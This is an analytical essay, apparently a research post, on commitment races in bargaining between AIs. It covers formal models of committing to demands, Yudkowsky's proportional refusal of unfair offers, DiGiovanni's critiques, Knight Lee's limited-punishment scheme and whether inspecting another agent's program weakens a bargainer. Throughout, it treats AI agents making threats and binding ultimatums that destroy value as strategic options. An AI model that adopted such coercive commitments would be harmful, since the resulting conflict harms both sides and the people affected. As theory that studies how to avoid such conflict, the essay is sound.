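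The remaining commitments are the ones he worries about. Responding to Alice's demand would weaken Bob's position, so an updateless Bob won't respond to it, and an updateless Alice won't respond to his. They are then back in a game of Chicken with simultaneous moves, where each has more reason to dare the more it expects the other to swerve. They may also start from different prior beliefs. Neither agent has been hasty or stupid, so this version of the problem would remain even if both had unlimited time to think.

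### Conflict without mistaken beliefs

In the example with *q* at 0.75, Alice and Bob are wrong about each other, so one could fairly object that it shows only what happens to agents with bad beliefs. Economists' formal models of Schelling's idea partly answer this objection, because if conflict occurs in a Nash equilibrium, it doesn't come from a mistake about the other's strategy.

Crawford published the first such model in 1982, and *Essays on the Impact of Commitment on Bargaining and Efficiency* (Dutta, 2012) describes and extends it. Both players make a demand at the same time. If the demands are incompatible, each player then chooses whether to stick to its own or back down. Making a demand carries no penalty, but backing down does, and each player learns the size of its penalty only after making its demand. In the simplest case the penalty is either zero or more than the whole prize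 is worth, so a player can either back down freely or would lose more by backing down than it could gain.

A fair split can be unstable here. Suppose Alice and Bob both plan to demand 50, and Bob considers demanding nearly 100 instead. Each has an independent probability *h* of being stuck with their demand. With probability *h*(1 − *h*), Bob is stuck and Alice is free, so she concedes and he gains almost 50. With probability *h*², both are stuck and he loses the 50 he would have had. If Bob is free, he can back down and do at least as well as before. The larger demand therefore raises his average payoff when *h* is below 1/2. At *h* = 0.4, the first case adds about 12 to his average payoff and the second subtracts 8.

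In Crawford's version each player learns only its own cost, but the puzzle about Alice and Bob excludes such private information. Dutta studies a version in which both players learn both costs. Even then, every equilibrium involves some disagreement if the chance of being stuck is below 1/2, and some equilibria still do if the chance is higher.

Other assumptions about the cost of backing down lead to much less conflict. Dutta also considers costs that both players know from the start and that grow with the amount conceded. Suppose each unit conceded costs one unit. If Alice demands 80, Bob can demand 55, which puts the total 35 over the 100 available. If Bob backed down, he would get 20 at a cost of 35, so he would rather have no deal. If Alice backs down, she gets 45 at a cost of 35, which still leaves her 10. Bob therefore sticks to his demand and Alice concedes, so her high demand has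 only helped him stand firm. In equilibrium, neither player demands more than about 67, the demands are compatible, and the possible splits narrow to 50/50 as the costs rise equally for both players. In a later paper, *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta again finds immediate agreement between players who would renegotiate a wasteful arrangement, though other equilibria involve delay.

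This mechanism works only if one side can still concede after the demands clash. Alice and Bob's commitments are fully binding, so neither has any room to back down that the other could exploit.

Ellingsen and Miettinen proposed a different model in 2008. Each player can stay flexible or give up a small amount to try to commit to a demand. If only one player ends up committed, it gets its demand and the other gets the rest. If both end up committed to incompatible demands, both get nothing. For simplicity, suppose that two flexible players split the 100 evenly.

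*Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei 2025) explains why players in this situation never commit to moderate demands. It starts with the case where attempts to commit always succeed. A player has no reason to pay to commit to 50, because a flexible player does at least as well without paying. So if Alice commits, she will demand more than 50. A commitment by Bob to 70 would then clash with any commitment Alice might make, just as a commitment to 100 would, and it would win him less if she stayed flexible. Bob does better by choosing randomly between committing to 100 and staying flexible, and the same is true of Alice.

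When attempts always succeed, three outcomes are consistent with this reasoning. In two of them, one player takes everything and the other stays flexible. In the third, both players randomise between committing and staying flexible. If an attempt reduces a player's payoff by 1 unit, each player in this third outcome stays flexible only 2% of the time, because at that rate flexibility and commitment both yield 1 unit on average. As a result, they clash in about 96% of encounters.

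When attempts to commit can fail, things look worse in one respect, because the peaceful outcomes disappear. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability 0.8. If Alice's succeeds, Bob gets nothing whether or not he tried to commit. If hers fails, Bob gets 50 by staying flexible, but trying to commit gets him 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 90 on average, less the small cost of the attempt. So he should try whatever he expects Alice to do, and so should she. Both attempts succeed 64% of the time, leaving Alice and Bob with nothing. Each averages 18 before the cost, although each would have had 50 if commitment had been impossible. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* attributes this result partly to timing. It describes mutual aggressive attempts as potentially unavoidable when players can make them only before negotiations begin and can't be certain of success.

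*Tough negotiations* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2014) models commitments that decay at random times. The players first commit to incompatible offers and then agree once one side's commitment has decayed, so the conflict only delays agreement. The faster commitments decay, the more equal the eventual terms. An AI's perfect, permanent commitment would remove this route to agreement.

In Pei's own model, the players bargain repeatedly, over a new surplus each period. Each can either stay flexible or accept a small loss to commit to a share between half and the whole. If their commitments clash, that period's surplus is destroyed. If both stay flexible, they divide the surplus as they did the last time they avoided a clash, so each division sets a precedent. When they meet only once, they behave as in the 2008 model and never commit to less than the whole surplus. But if they meet repeatedly,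 are patient and lose little by committing, there are equilibria in which both commit to exactly half in almost every period.

The reason is that giving in now also means getting less later. Suppose the current precedent is an even split. A flexible player who meets a demand for everything gets nothing now, and in these equilibria the new precedent leaves it with nothing in later periods too. If it had committed to half, it would have lost one period's surplus but kept the even precedent, which is worth a small sacrifice. Since each player almost always commits to half, a demand for everything almost always fails. Both players still demand everything occasionally, so they sometimes clash, but rarely. Pei proves only that such equilibria exist and notes that much more wasteful ones do too. Two AIs that expected to deal with each other for a long time might be in a similar position, but two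 that bargain once over something very large would not be.

In all of these models, a player who commits fixes a number regardless of what the other commits to, so the models can't be used to refute the view that conditional commitments are enough. The 2008 model in which attempts to commit can fail even resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma, since each player does better by attempting to commit but both would be better off if neither did. Alice and Bob could escape this if Alice could commit in time to staying flexible provided that Bob does too. But this works because flexible players in the example get an even split that nobody disputes. Without an agreed default, Alice and Bob would have to bargain over what should replace the race to commit.

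### How much the argument claims

DiGiovanni doesn't expect hawkish demands to be the norm. They are generally riskier than fair ones, because more kinds of agents would accept a symmetrical division. He also thinks evolution tends to produce agents that care about symmetrical fairness for its own sake. But AIs could differ greatly from one another and from us, and he sees no basis for being very confident that all of them would think the risk of conflict outweighs the expected gain from exploiting others. So he claims only that rational miscoordination is possible.

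Even so, a few hawkish agents could cause a fair amount of conflict, because only one side needs to be greedy. Bob's demand of 70 clashes with Alice's if she insists on 50. If one agent in twenty demanded 70 and the rest insisted on 50, about one in ten random pairings would end in conflict. The hawks would do very badly in such a population, and would have a strong reason to lower their demands if they knew what the others demanded and could still change their own.

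A commenter on DiGiovanni's post asked why humans shouldn't leave these problems to AIs, which should eventually be better at game theory. He replied that being good at other problems doesn't guarantee being good at this one, and that early AIs might face it before they had thought much about it. Human developers might also build bad commitments into them. He suggested at least telling AIs that follow human intentions to be cautious when they think they must decide such questions without consulting anyone. He added that the humans they consult would need to understand the problem too.

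## The case for partial refusal of unfair demands

A demand for 70 is worth committing to only if enough of the agents facing it will settle for 30. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, therefore blames the agents that settle. In a reply to Kokotajlo, he wrote that commitment races arise only between agents who will "act like idiots" when they meet a counterpart that seems committed. If Bob knows that Alice won't simply give way, he gains nothing by committing first.

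Yudkowsky's example is an Ultimatum Game over $10. The other player demands $6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise, while Yudkowsky thinks $5 each is fair. He would accept with a probability slightly below 5/6. The demander then averages slightly less than 5/6 × $6 = $5, so it would have done better to ask for $5. He would accept a demand for $9 with a probability slightly below 5/9, so the demander would again average slightly less than $5. Committing earlier doesn't help the demander, because his probability of accepting depends only on how much it demands.

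He came to this view through the Prisoner's Dilemma. He doubted that two perfectly sane agents who knew all about each other would have no choice but to defect, so he looked for a decision theory that avoided that outcome. He recommends the same doubt about commitment races, especially if the reasoning implies that the agent that thinks less should win. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni objects that solving a collective action problem like the Prisoner's Dilemma is not much evidence that bargaining problems can be solved too.

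### What refusing costs

In the division of 100, Alice would accept Bob's demand for 70 with a probability just below 5/7, because above 5/7 demanding 70 becomes a better bet for him than 50. If he would get 30 from fighting, she has to accept less than half the time, but she can accept more often if he dislikes risk. She therefore has to know how he values conflict and gambles, which is possible here because the puzzle excludes private information.

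Suppose Bob demands 70 anyway. He averages almost 50, about what a fair demand would have got him. Alice averages about 21 (5/7 × 30), when she could have had 30 by giving in. Her rule leaves her worse off against Bob, so she gains from it only if it leads some counterparts to lower their demands.

Suppose every counterpart would demand 70 from an agent that always gives in, leaving it 30. If Alice adopts partial refusal instead, a share *r* of counterparts notice and demand 50, and the rest still demand 70. She then averages 50*r* + 21.4(1 − *r*), which is more than 30 when *r* is above 0.3. If she refused every demand for 70, she would average 50*r*, which is more than 30 only when *r* is above 0.6. Partial refusal is therefore much easier to justify than total refusal, provided that counterparts who notice it do switch to 50 even though they gain very little by switching.

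### When the two sides disagree about fairness

The rule causes little loss when everyone knows about it and thinks an even split is fair, because nobody then has a reason to ask for more. But suppose Alice and Bob each believe that their fair share is 6 out of 10. Bob demands 6. Alice thinks he should get 4, so she accepts with a probability below 4/6, which keeps his average below 4 and hers below about 2.7. They end in conflict more than a third of the time, although neither was trying to exploit the other.

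Smaller disagreements also cause a fair amount of conflict. If each side thinks that 51 out of 100 is its fair share, about 4% of demands end in conflict. At 55 the figure is 18%, and at 70 it is 57%.

The rule still does much better than rigid insistence. In Kokotajlo's example of two AIs that define bullying differently, Alice insists on 67 while Bob thinks she should get 50. If Bob follows the rule, he accepts her demand almost 75% of the time, so the chance of war falls from 100% to roughly 25%.

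### Stepping down

Yudkowsky's earlier proposal, *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, deals with honest disagreement more directly. Two players play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first player thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it is fair for the first player to get 11 and the second to get 13.

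If the first player accepted (11, 13), it would give others a reason to adopt self-serving ideas of fairness. Yudkowsky suggests that the first player could accept (10, 11) instead. The second player would then get less than the 12 it would have had by agreeing to equal shares, so it gains nothing from its unusual idea of fairness. The second player can accept (10, 11) for a similar reason, since the first player gets less than the 11 that the second thought it deserved. Both do better than the 8 they would get from defecting throughout.

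More generally, each player writes a list of outcomes it will accept, starting with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for that player and slightly worse for the other, as in (100, 100), (98, 99), (96, 98). The players look for an outcome that is on both lists, and fall back on conflict only if there is none.

Suppose Alice considers 50 each fair, while Bob thinks he should get 56 and Alice 44. Each step down a player's list reduces that player's share by 2 units and the other player's by 1. After six steps, both lists reach an outcome where Alice gets 38, Bob gets 44, and the remaining 18 units go to waste. If Bob claims 62 instead, the lists meet where Alice gets 26 and Bob gets 38. Each extra unit Bob claims leaves him with one unit less, and he would have received 50 if he had agreed to Alice's split.

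Stepping down avoids conflict here, but it can waste more than proportional refusal does. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post had already described a form of probabilistic refusal. In the dispute between (12, 12) and (11, 13), the first player accepts the second's proposal 80% of the time, and otherwise both defect and get 8. The second player averages 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, no more than it would get from equal shares. The first averages 10.4. Both do better on average than they would by stepping down to (10, 11).

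The amount wasted by stepping down depends on the size of the steps. Stuart Armstrong suggested removing the penalty on the other player, so that each player gets the share that the other considers fair for them. If Alice and Bob each claim 60 out of 100 and conflict is worth 0 to both, the methods compare as follows.

| Method | Average payoffs | Chance of conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional refusal of one side's demand | 40 for the demander, 27 for the other | 33% |
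| Steps that cost oneself 2 and the other 1 | 20 each | none |
| Steps that cost oneself 10 and the other 1 | 38 each | none |
| Armstrong's version | 40 each | none |

Armstrong's version looks best, but under it Bob loses nothing by claiming more, because only Alice's idea of fairness determines what he gets. Another commenter pointed out that an agent might then claim more on a whim. Agents that prefer to hurt others whenever they lose nothing by it, which the commenter called "pirates", would certainly do so, but even a tiny penalty would restrain them.

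Yudkowsky thought the penalty might need to be larger, because some agents do accept unfair terms. Suppose one counterpart in five gives in when Bob claims 60. Compared with claiming 50, he gains 10 units from that one, so he must lose at least 2.5 with each of the other four to make the claim unprofitable. Proportional refusal needs the same adjustment, so agents that always give in make conflict more likely for everyone else.

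*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) formalises and generalises the proposal. It gives each player a "fair set", the set of outcomes in which that player doesn't feel exploited.

### Counterparts that do not respond

DiGiovanni's main objection would apply even if everyone agreed about fairness. He calls the plan of committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are the "Fair Policy". He argues that it solves the problem only under one of two assumptions. One is that virtually all agents capable of high-stakes bargaining will adopt it, which might follow if they all reasoned alike. The other is that the counterpart will respond to your policy by choosing whatever policy does best against it.

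DiGiovanni doubts the second assumption because Alice, who uses the Fair Policy, doesn't behave that way herself. She won't choose her policy in response to Bob's, since that would let him exploit her, and Bob may refuse to respond to hers for the same reason. If he expects most agents to comply with an unconditional demand, he may commit to 70 without looking at Alice's policy, and then her refusal can't change his demand. DiGiovanni claims only that Alice shouldn't be extremely confident that Bob won't reason this way. He adds that insisting on fairness against everyone is risky if some agents may already be committed to high demands.

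A commenter in the exchange with Yudkowsky added that the other player could check which division Alice considers fair, and punish her more the further it is from the division that player prefers. Alice would do best against this player by adopting its idea of fairness, so the incentive meant to keep Bob from making unfair demands can also be used against her.

Yudkowsky replied that he expected superintelligent agents to play in a way that gave neither side a reason to try to be one level more sophisticated than the other. Against an opponent that tried anyway, he would refuse anything less than $9, and no amount of extra sophistication would change his answer. The commenter granted that a superintelligence could behave like this but asked why most of them would. A new AI that believed others were simulating it and adapting to it would have good reason to be stubborn instead. Refusing would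 also hurt both Yudkowsky and his opponent.

Part of this disagreement comes from confusing exploitation with harm. Kokotajlo pointed out that exploitation requires the exploiter to benefit. Nobody can exploit an agent that never rewards threats, but somebody may still carry out a threat against it. So Yudkowsky's rule can work as intended and still leave Alice at war with an agent that committed before learning about the rule.

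Kokotajlo largely agreed with Yudkowsky about how rational agents would behave. An agent that refuses $4 when the alternative is nothing is neither a bully nor a coward in Kokotajlo's sense. But he worried that people might build bullies and cowards anyway, because standard accounts of rationality recommend acting that way, or that an AI might pick up such habits before it was wise enough to drop them.

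Kokotajlo also gave what is probably the best argument for optimism. Aggressive commitments are attractive only to an agent that expects its counterparts to give way. If it expects many of them to resist exploitation, it has reason to be moderate, since bullying would mostly get it into fights and might even unite others against it. Bob doesn't have to read Alice's policy to be deterred, as long as he has roughly the right idea of what agents in general are like. Kokotajlo thought that people already had many such defences from evolution and culture, and that AIs might inherit some of them. But he wasn't confident that these effects were strong enough to eliminate the problem.

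Another participant, who had worked on the problem since 2009, didn't see how to generalise Yudkowsky's rule into a theory of decision-making. Yudkowsky agreed there was a basic structural problem he didn't know how to resolve. He had meant to describe properties that a solution would need, and didn't claim to have derived one from first principles.

In *Taboo "equilibrium"*, DiGiovanni argues that saying Bob doesn't want to be exploited, or would want to punish unfair demands, doesn't explain his choice unless one also says why he would reason that way. This objection applies to the Fair Policy, and equally to DiGiovanni's own earlier remark that conceding would make one an "exploitable sucker". One way to answer it is to use the calculation with *r* above, where Alice's case for refusing depends on how many counterparts she expects to respond. She could reasonably refuse even if she wasn't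 at all sure of avoiding conflict.

### Why an agent might decline to step down

DiGiovanni accepts that once both sides have agreed to the step-down procedure, they avoid conflict and neither gains by making a larger demand. He questions whether both would agree to it.

He imagines an AI called Friendly, which shares human values, and another called Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is very confident that Friendly will back down if there is no procedure, and doesn't think conflict would be especially bad for itself. Friendly has not yet committed to a demand. Clippy opts out of the procedure because it reasons that if it agrees, Friendly will know that the worst kind of conflict has been ruled out and will demand more.

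Clippy could sensibly opt out of the procedure. Suppose, for illustration, that it demands 70 and would get 20 from a conflict. It thinks that if it opts out, there is a 90% chance that Friendly will settle for 30 and a 10% chance that Friendly will insist on 50. Opting out is then worth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 20 = 65. If Clippy joins, it would get, say, 48 instead of 20 when their demands clash. If Friendly's demands stayed the same, joining would be worth 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 48, or about 68, so Clippy would join. But if Clippy thinks that joining would raise the chance of Friendly insisting on 50 to one half, joining is worth only 59. Joining is better than opting out only if that chance stays below about 23%.

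DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy shouldn't be so confident that Friendly will back down, but he says this needs a separate argument. As a remedy, he suggests that Friendly could commit not to demand more if Clippy joins than it would have if Clippy had opted out. In the example, this would bring the value of joining back to 68.

The difficulty is in proving such a commitment. Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have done if it had believed something else, after a period in which many other things could have affected its decision. The remedy also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's willingness to join. DiGiovanni doesn't think these obstacles are insurmountable, but he wouldn't assume that AIs will overcome them by default. (Some versions of safe Pareto improvements try to avoid the problem by replacing the conflict with a less costly outcome while leaving the original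 demands alone.)

### Lee's proposal and its revision

In April 2025, Knight Lee argued in *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have little trouble with these problems. Lee considered AIs in distant parts of the universe that can learn about each other only through simulation. He argued that such AIs wouldn't need to rush to commit. An AI could think for as long as it liked, provided that it committed before simulating the other and didn't become too complex for the other to simulate.

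Each AI would therefore commit to a share of the pie without looking at the other's commitment, and would include a limited punishment if the shares overlapped. Suppose both commit to 51%. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then destroys another 0.5% for every 1% by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each punishment triggers a smaller one in return, so the shares settle at a final value *y*, where *y* = 49 − 0.5 × (51 − *y*), which gives 47% each. Proportional refusal would waste about as much, leaving 49% on average for the demander and 47% for the other.

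The second punishment has the same purpose as the penalty in Yudkowsky's lists. If Alice only cut Bob back to 49, he could commit to demanding 70 at no risk, because he would get 70 if she asked for 30 or less and 49 otherwise.

On 13 April Lee noted that the proposal required both AIs to choose a commitment without accidentally imagining the other accurately enough to be influenced by its threats, but he still gave it a 75% chance of working. By 16 April he had found a flaw he called potentially fatal. It concerned agents that have made themselves as unable to negotiate as a rock, which he called rocks with ultimatums.

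Alice might add an exception to her commitment and yield to a rock, but only if it became one without knowing that she would make this exception. On Lee's assumptions, the exception saves her from some conflicts without encouraging anyone to become a rock, since it excludes every agent that her choice could have influenced. But if agents like Alice all make the exception, an agent that turns itself into a rock without understanding why this works will win. This may restart the race to commit and give an advantage to the agents that understand least.

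A commenter argued that Alice should refuse the rock anyway. Her refusal would be aimed at the earlier decision to become a rock, so it wouldn't matter that the rock could no longer respond. If unfair agents often turned themselves into rocks and hid the rocks' origins, others would learn to suspect and refuse all rocks, and the trick would stop working. Lee thought this might be a better account than his own, but it requires Alice's policy to influence the decisions of agents that may be too simple to simulate her. At first this seemed impossible to him. He later thought it might work if her decisions were built from simpler procedures that such agents could anticipate, though he was less certain than before that commitment races end fairly.

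Lee kept the weaker claim that when both sides race to commit, limited punishments can stop a small overlap between their commitments from turning into a disaster. His formula supports this, but only for small overlaps. If both AIs commit to 55%, each gets 35%. If both commit to 60%, each gets 20%, and if both commit to two thirds, they destroy the whole pie.

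## Whether looking at the other program, or adapting to it, has a cost

DiGiovanni admits that his 2023 argument for committing early was imprecise about what counts as "influence" and which kinds of waiting mean giving it up. Some kinds seem harmless, since the argument gives no reason to think Bob would weaken his position by spending years thinking about strategy while learning nothing about Alice's program.

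DiGiovanni now separates two ways Bob could try to avoid a clash. Bob could look, meaning he finds out what Alice's program would demand before choosing his own program. Or he could choose without looking but submit a program that adapts, meaning it lowers its demand if the two sides' demands would otherwise clash. DiGiovanni thinks either would give Alice a reason to demand more from Bob.

### Looking first

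Suppose Alice has registered her program on a server that both agents trust. Before committing, Bob can open the server, see what her program would demand against each program he might submit, and pick one whose demand is compatible with hers. That would mostly remove the risk of conflict. But Alice can write her program so that its demand depends on whether Bob opened the server.

Alice would reason that if Bob looked at her program, he probably did so to fit his own program to her demands, which makes him more likely than other agents to accept them. She therefore expects to do better by demanding more if he looked, and adds a clause that does this. Bob can predict this before he decides whether to look. Looking would let him avoid conflict, but he would probably get a worse deal. He could get a better one by committing without looking, at the risk of conflict if Alice's demand turns out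 to be incompatible with his. DiGiovanni concludes that Bob might prefer not to look, depending on his values, his tolerance for risk and how he expects to fare in a conflict.

This gives Bob's "influence" a fairly definite meaning, which is the difference between what Alice's program demands from a Bob who hasn't looked at it and what it demands from a Bob who has. Alice may have fixed her program long before Bob acts, so he can't change the program itself.

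Alice might not need the clause in this form. She cares whether Bob chose his program in response to her demands, and DiGiovanni calls looking a "crude proxy" for that. If she can detect such a response directly, she can make her demand depend on it instead. If she can't write either clause, she could watch the server, wait until Bob opens it, and then lock in a program that always demands a lot. This seems less reliable, because she can't lock in her program until Bob has looked. What he sees is therefore not final, and he might lock in a demand of 50 before she reacts.

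### What looking is worth

DiGiovanni's argument shows how Bob could lose by looking, but not how much or how often. A small calculation with the division of 100 helps.

Suppose Alice always demands 70 if Bob has looked at her program. If he hasn't, she demands 50 with probability *p* and 70 otherwise. Bob gets 30 for certain if he looks. If he demands 50 without looking, he gets 50*p* on average, which is better when *p* is above 0.6. In this extreme case, looking is useless to him anyway, since he could also get 30 by demanding 30 without looking.

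A more realistic assumption is that only some Alices have thought of the clause. Suppose a fraction *r* of those who demand 50 from a blind Bob would demand 70 if he looked. Bob gains 30 by looking if Alice would have demanded 70 anyway, because he gives way instead of fighting. He loses 20 by looking if she has the clause and would otherwise have demanded 50. On average, looking earns him 30 + 20*p*(1 − *r*) and staying blind earns him 50*p*, so looking is better when *r* is below 1.5(1 − *p*)/*p*. At *p* = 0.8, that threshold is 0.375.

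| Share of 50-demanders with the clause (*r*), at *p* = 0.8 | Bob's average if he looks | Bob's average if he stays blind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 42.8 | 40 |
| 0.375 | 40 | 40 |
| 0.6 | 36.4 | 40 |
| 1 | 30 | 40 |

The threshold falls as Bob becomes more confident that Alice is moderate. At *p* = 0.9 it is about 0.17, and at *p* = 0.95 it is about 0.08. If Bob thinks conflict is unlikely, he has little to gain by looking, so even a small risk of encountering the clause deters him.

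Bob's choice also depends on his attitude to conflict and risk, and on the size of the penalty. If fighting is worth 20 to him instead of 0, and every Alice carries the clause, he stays blind when *p* is above 1/3. If fighting is worth 0 but he values units by their square root, as a cautious agent might, he stays blind only when *p* is above about 0.77. If he values units at face value and fighting at 0, but every Alice demands 90 from a Bob who looks, he stays blind when *p* is above 0.2.

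When Bob stays blind at *p* = 0.8, one encounter in five ends in conflict. These conflicts are all with the Alices who always demand 70, and who would have got it if he had looked. The Alices who carry the clause demand 50 from a blind Bob, so they don't fight him. But if no Alice carried the clause, Bob would look every time and there would be no conflict.

### Adapting without looking

Suppose Bob stays blind but submits a program that adapts. It starts from a demand of 50, checks whether this would clash with Alice's demand, and lowers it to 30 if so. DiGiovanni thinks this runs into the same problem, because Alice has an incentive to add a different clause, under which her program demands more from any program that lowers its demand to avoid a clash. If she does, Bob gets 30, whereas a rigid program would have got him 50. The calculation above still applies, with *r* now the share of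 50-demanders that have this clause. At *p* = 0.8, Bob does better with a rigid program if *r* is above 0.375.

Bob might look at Alice's program without her knowing, but he can't hide what kind of program he has submitted, because each has verified the other's program by the time they bargain. The penalty for adapting is therefore harder to escape than the penalty for looking.

The penalty for adapting depends on how Bob's program checks for a clash. As DiGiovanni describes it, the program checks whether Alice's program would clash with the unadjusted part of Bob's, which simply demands 50. Suppose Alice's program demands 50 from rigid programs and 70 from adaptive ones. It would demand 50 from the unadjusted part, so the check finds no clash and Bob's program keeps its demand of 50. But Bob's program as a whole is adaptive, so Alice's demands 70 and they fight. Alice gains from demanding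 more of adaptive programs only if Bob's program responds to what hers demands from it as a whole.

So if Bob writes the check in the way DiGiovanni describes, Alice can't profit by singling out adaptive programs. She can still demand 70 from everyone. His program would then give way, but she would clash with every rigid Bob, so this beats demanding 50 only if more than 5/7 of the Bobs she might meet are adaptive. This makes adapting safer for Bob than DiGiovanni's account suggests, though not completely safe. (Renegotiation programs, which try to make conflict less costly, use a similar safeguard.)

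### When information does harm

Extra information can lower an agent's expected payoff in a game, because other players may respond to the fact that the agent has it. This can't happen in a decision that involves nobody else, because the agent can always ignore the information. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) explains that every player will react, directly or indirectly, to a change in an information channel, so a player may prefer to have less information. An early example is Schelling's bargainer who benefits from being unable to receive messages.

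The server is such a channel, and whoever runs it may have some power over the outcome. *On the value of information in a strategic conflict* (Kamien, Tauman and Zamir, 1990) analyses an outsider, called a "maven", who isn't playing but knows something relevant to the players. It defines the set of outcomes that the maven can make the game's only Nash equilibrium by passing on information. An operator who decided what Alice and Bob could learn about each other's programs would be in a similar position, so the two agents would need to trust the operator to be neutral as well as accurate.

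In *Do People Make Strategic Moves?*, Poulsen and Roos (2009) built and tested a game that closely resembles Bob's choice about the server. Two players, A and B, divide 100 points under the same rules as Alice and Bob, except that each can demand any whole number from 0 to 100. Before A makes a demand, B decides irrevocably whether to see it. A learns B's decision before making the demand.

If B has chosen to look, A can demand 99 or 100, and B's best response is to take what is left, at most 1 point. If B has chosen not to look, A can't count on B to lower its demand to fit A's. Poulsen and Roos predict that both will then demand 50, so B should refuse to look. They also consider a version in which A doesn't learn what B decided. B's decision then can't affect A's demand, so B has no reason not to look. A foresees this and demands 99 or 100.

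The experiment took place at the University of Copenhagen in 2006. Each subject kept the same role for 15 rounds, played each round with a randomly chosen partner, and earned money for points. When A could see B's decision, at first fewer than 40% of B players refused to look, but more than 85% refused towards the end, and the average was 70.7%. When A couldn't see the decision, only 18.2% refused. In another version, where B decided after A had made the demand, 11.2% refused.

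These results suggest that people can learn the logic of staying blind, but only slowly, even in a simple game with full feedback after every round. Capable AIs may not need the practice. But staying blind is riskier for Bob than the game suggests. When B doesn't look, any two demands that add up to 100 form an equilibrium, and Poulsen and Roos assume that players will choose 50 each because it is the obvious equal division. This amounts to setting *p* at 1 in the sum above. Neither Alice nor Bob can safely make that assumption.

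*Value of information in noncooperative games* raises a related difficulty. When a game has several equilibria, and their number changes with the players' information, there is no unique way to compare play before and after a change in that information. The effect of looking therefore depends on what would have happened otherwise. If Bob looks and Alice then demands 70, he gets 30 units. That is 20 fewer than in a blind game where both demand 50, but the same as in a blind game where Alice demands 70 and Bob 30.

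### Why looking would be evidence of giving way

Alice's clause relies on inferring what Bob will accept from what he does. DiGiovanni claims only that choosing a program in response to Alice's demands is "some evidence" that Bob will concede to them. Weak evidence isn't enough because Alice, like Bob in the earlier calculation, gains by demanding 70 instead of 50 only if the other side gives way with a probability above 5/7. Suppose 40% of all Bobs would accept 30, and 60% of those who look would. Looking is then evidence that Bob will give way, but Alice would average 42 by demanding 70 from those who look, when she could have had 50.

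The inference is stronger if Bob looks before making any commitment. Once he has seen a fixed demand of 70, he gets 30 by giving way and nothing by refusing, so he gives way if he cares only about the consequences from then on. Alice can predict this without knowing much about him.

But Bob could first make a verifiable commitment never to accept less than 50, and only then look at Alice's program. Alice would then have no reason to treat his looking as a sign of weakness. However, looking would no longer protect him from conflict, since he would have to refuse a demand of 70 even if he saw that Alice would make it. He might still look to find out whether Alice would accept 30, in which case he could demand 70.

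Bob therefore seems to lose out because he is ready to give way, and looking at Alice's program hurts him only insofar as it reveals or creates that readiness. DiGiovanni makes a similar point about updateless agents. An updateless Bob has to decide whether to act on what he has seen. He could know Alice's program and still demand 50, as though he had never seen it.

### Secret looks and partial looks

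If Bob can look without Alice finding out, a clause that depends on looking never applies to him. He gets 50 from every Alice who demands 50 from a blind Bob, and 30 from every Alice who demands 70, which averages 30 + 20*p*. At *p* = 0.8 he gets 46 on average, compared with 40 if he stays blind. So it seems he should look secretly whenever he can.

But Alice can work this out too. If she thinks Bob could have looked secretly and would have given way to whatever he saw, she has reason to demand 70 whether or not she has any record of his looking. Poulsen and Roos predict this for the version of their game in which A can't see whether B decides to look. They predict that B will look and do just as badly as if A had watched. Even if Bob didn't look, Alice has the same reason to demand 70 unless he can prove that he didn't.

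Proving this could be hard. A log on the trusted server can show that Bob didn't open the file there, but not that he didn't get a copy from someone else or work out the contents by simulating Alice. An AI might find this easier to prove than a person would, if it could let others inspect its memory. Even so, the argument for staying blind requires that an agent can prove what it doesn't know. This doesn't follow from the puzzle's premise that each agent can prove what it is bound to do.

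A player may do worse in equilibrium after receiving more information, even though everyone else's information stays the same. Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that this classical observation compares the equilibria of two different games. He proves that if both situations are instead treated as parts of one larger game with incomplete information, the player who alone becomes better informed can't be worse off in equilibrium. This suggests that Bob is harmed by Alice's belief that he is informed rather than by the information itself, so a secret look is good for him as long as she doesn't expect it.

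Bob could also try to learn less by asking the server only whether a demand of 50 would clash with Alice's. If she can only demand 50 or 70, he can still work out her demand from the answer. If she could demand any number, a "yes" might mean 51 or 90, so Bob would have to decide in advance how far to lower his own demand.

A fixed drop limits what Alice can take from Bob. If his program lowers its demand from 50 to 40 after a clash, and no further, she gains nothing by demanding more than 60. But the limit also reduces his protection, because 40 still clashes with a demand of 70. The drop would prevent conflict only with Alices who demand between 51 and 60. The further Bob is willing to drop, the more kinds of Alice he can avoid conflict with, and the more he stands to lose to a clause.

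Alice may also have only rough information about Bob. In its research agenda on conflict between AIs, the Center on Long-Term Risk worries that agents may base their demands on coarse facts about each other, such as whether the other side uses a certain kind of commitment. Alice might then demand 70 from every Bob who had accessed the server, including one who had already committed to refusing that demand.

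### What the clause costs Alice

Including the clause is risky for Alice too, because she loses the even split she could have had with each Bob who looked and still refuses 70. She also loses it if the server wrongly reports that Bob looked when he had already locked in a demand of 50, because her program then demands 70 and they fight needlessly.

Alice can still have a reason to include the clause even if Bob foresees it and stays blind, so that it never applies. Bob decides whether to look before he knows what her program contains, so his decision depends on how common he thinks the clause is, and Alice can't persuade him to look just by leaving it out. If nobody looks, she loses nothing by including it, and if a few Bobs look and give way, she gains. At *p* = 0.8, Bobs will stay blind as long as they believe that more than 37.5% of the Alices who demand 50 include the clause. If they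 came to think it was rarer, they would start to look, and Alices would have a reason to adopt it again.

Alice might be able to prove that her program has no such clause by having the server certify that she demands the same amount whether or not Bob looked, without revealing the amount. Bob could then look without being penalised for it. If Alice fears that Bob might demand 70 without looking, she has some reason to want this proof, because she would rather he see her demand of 50 and match it.

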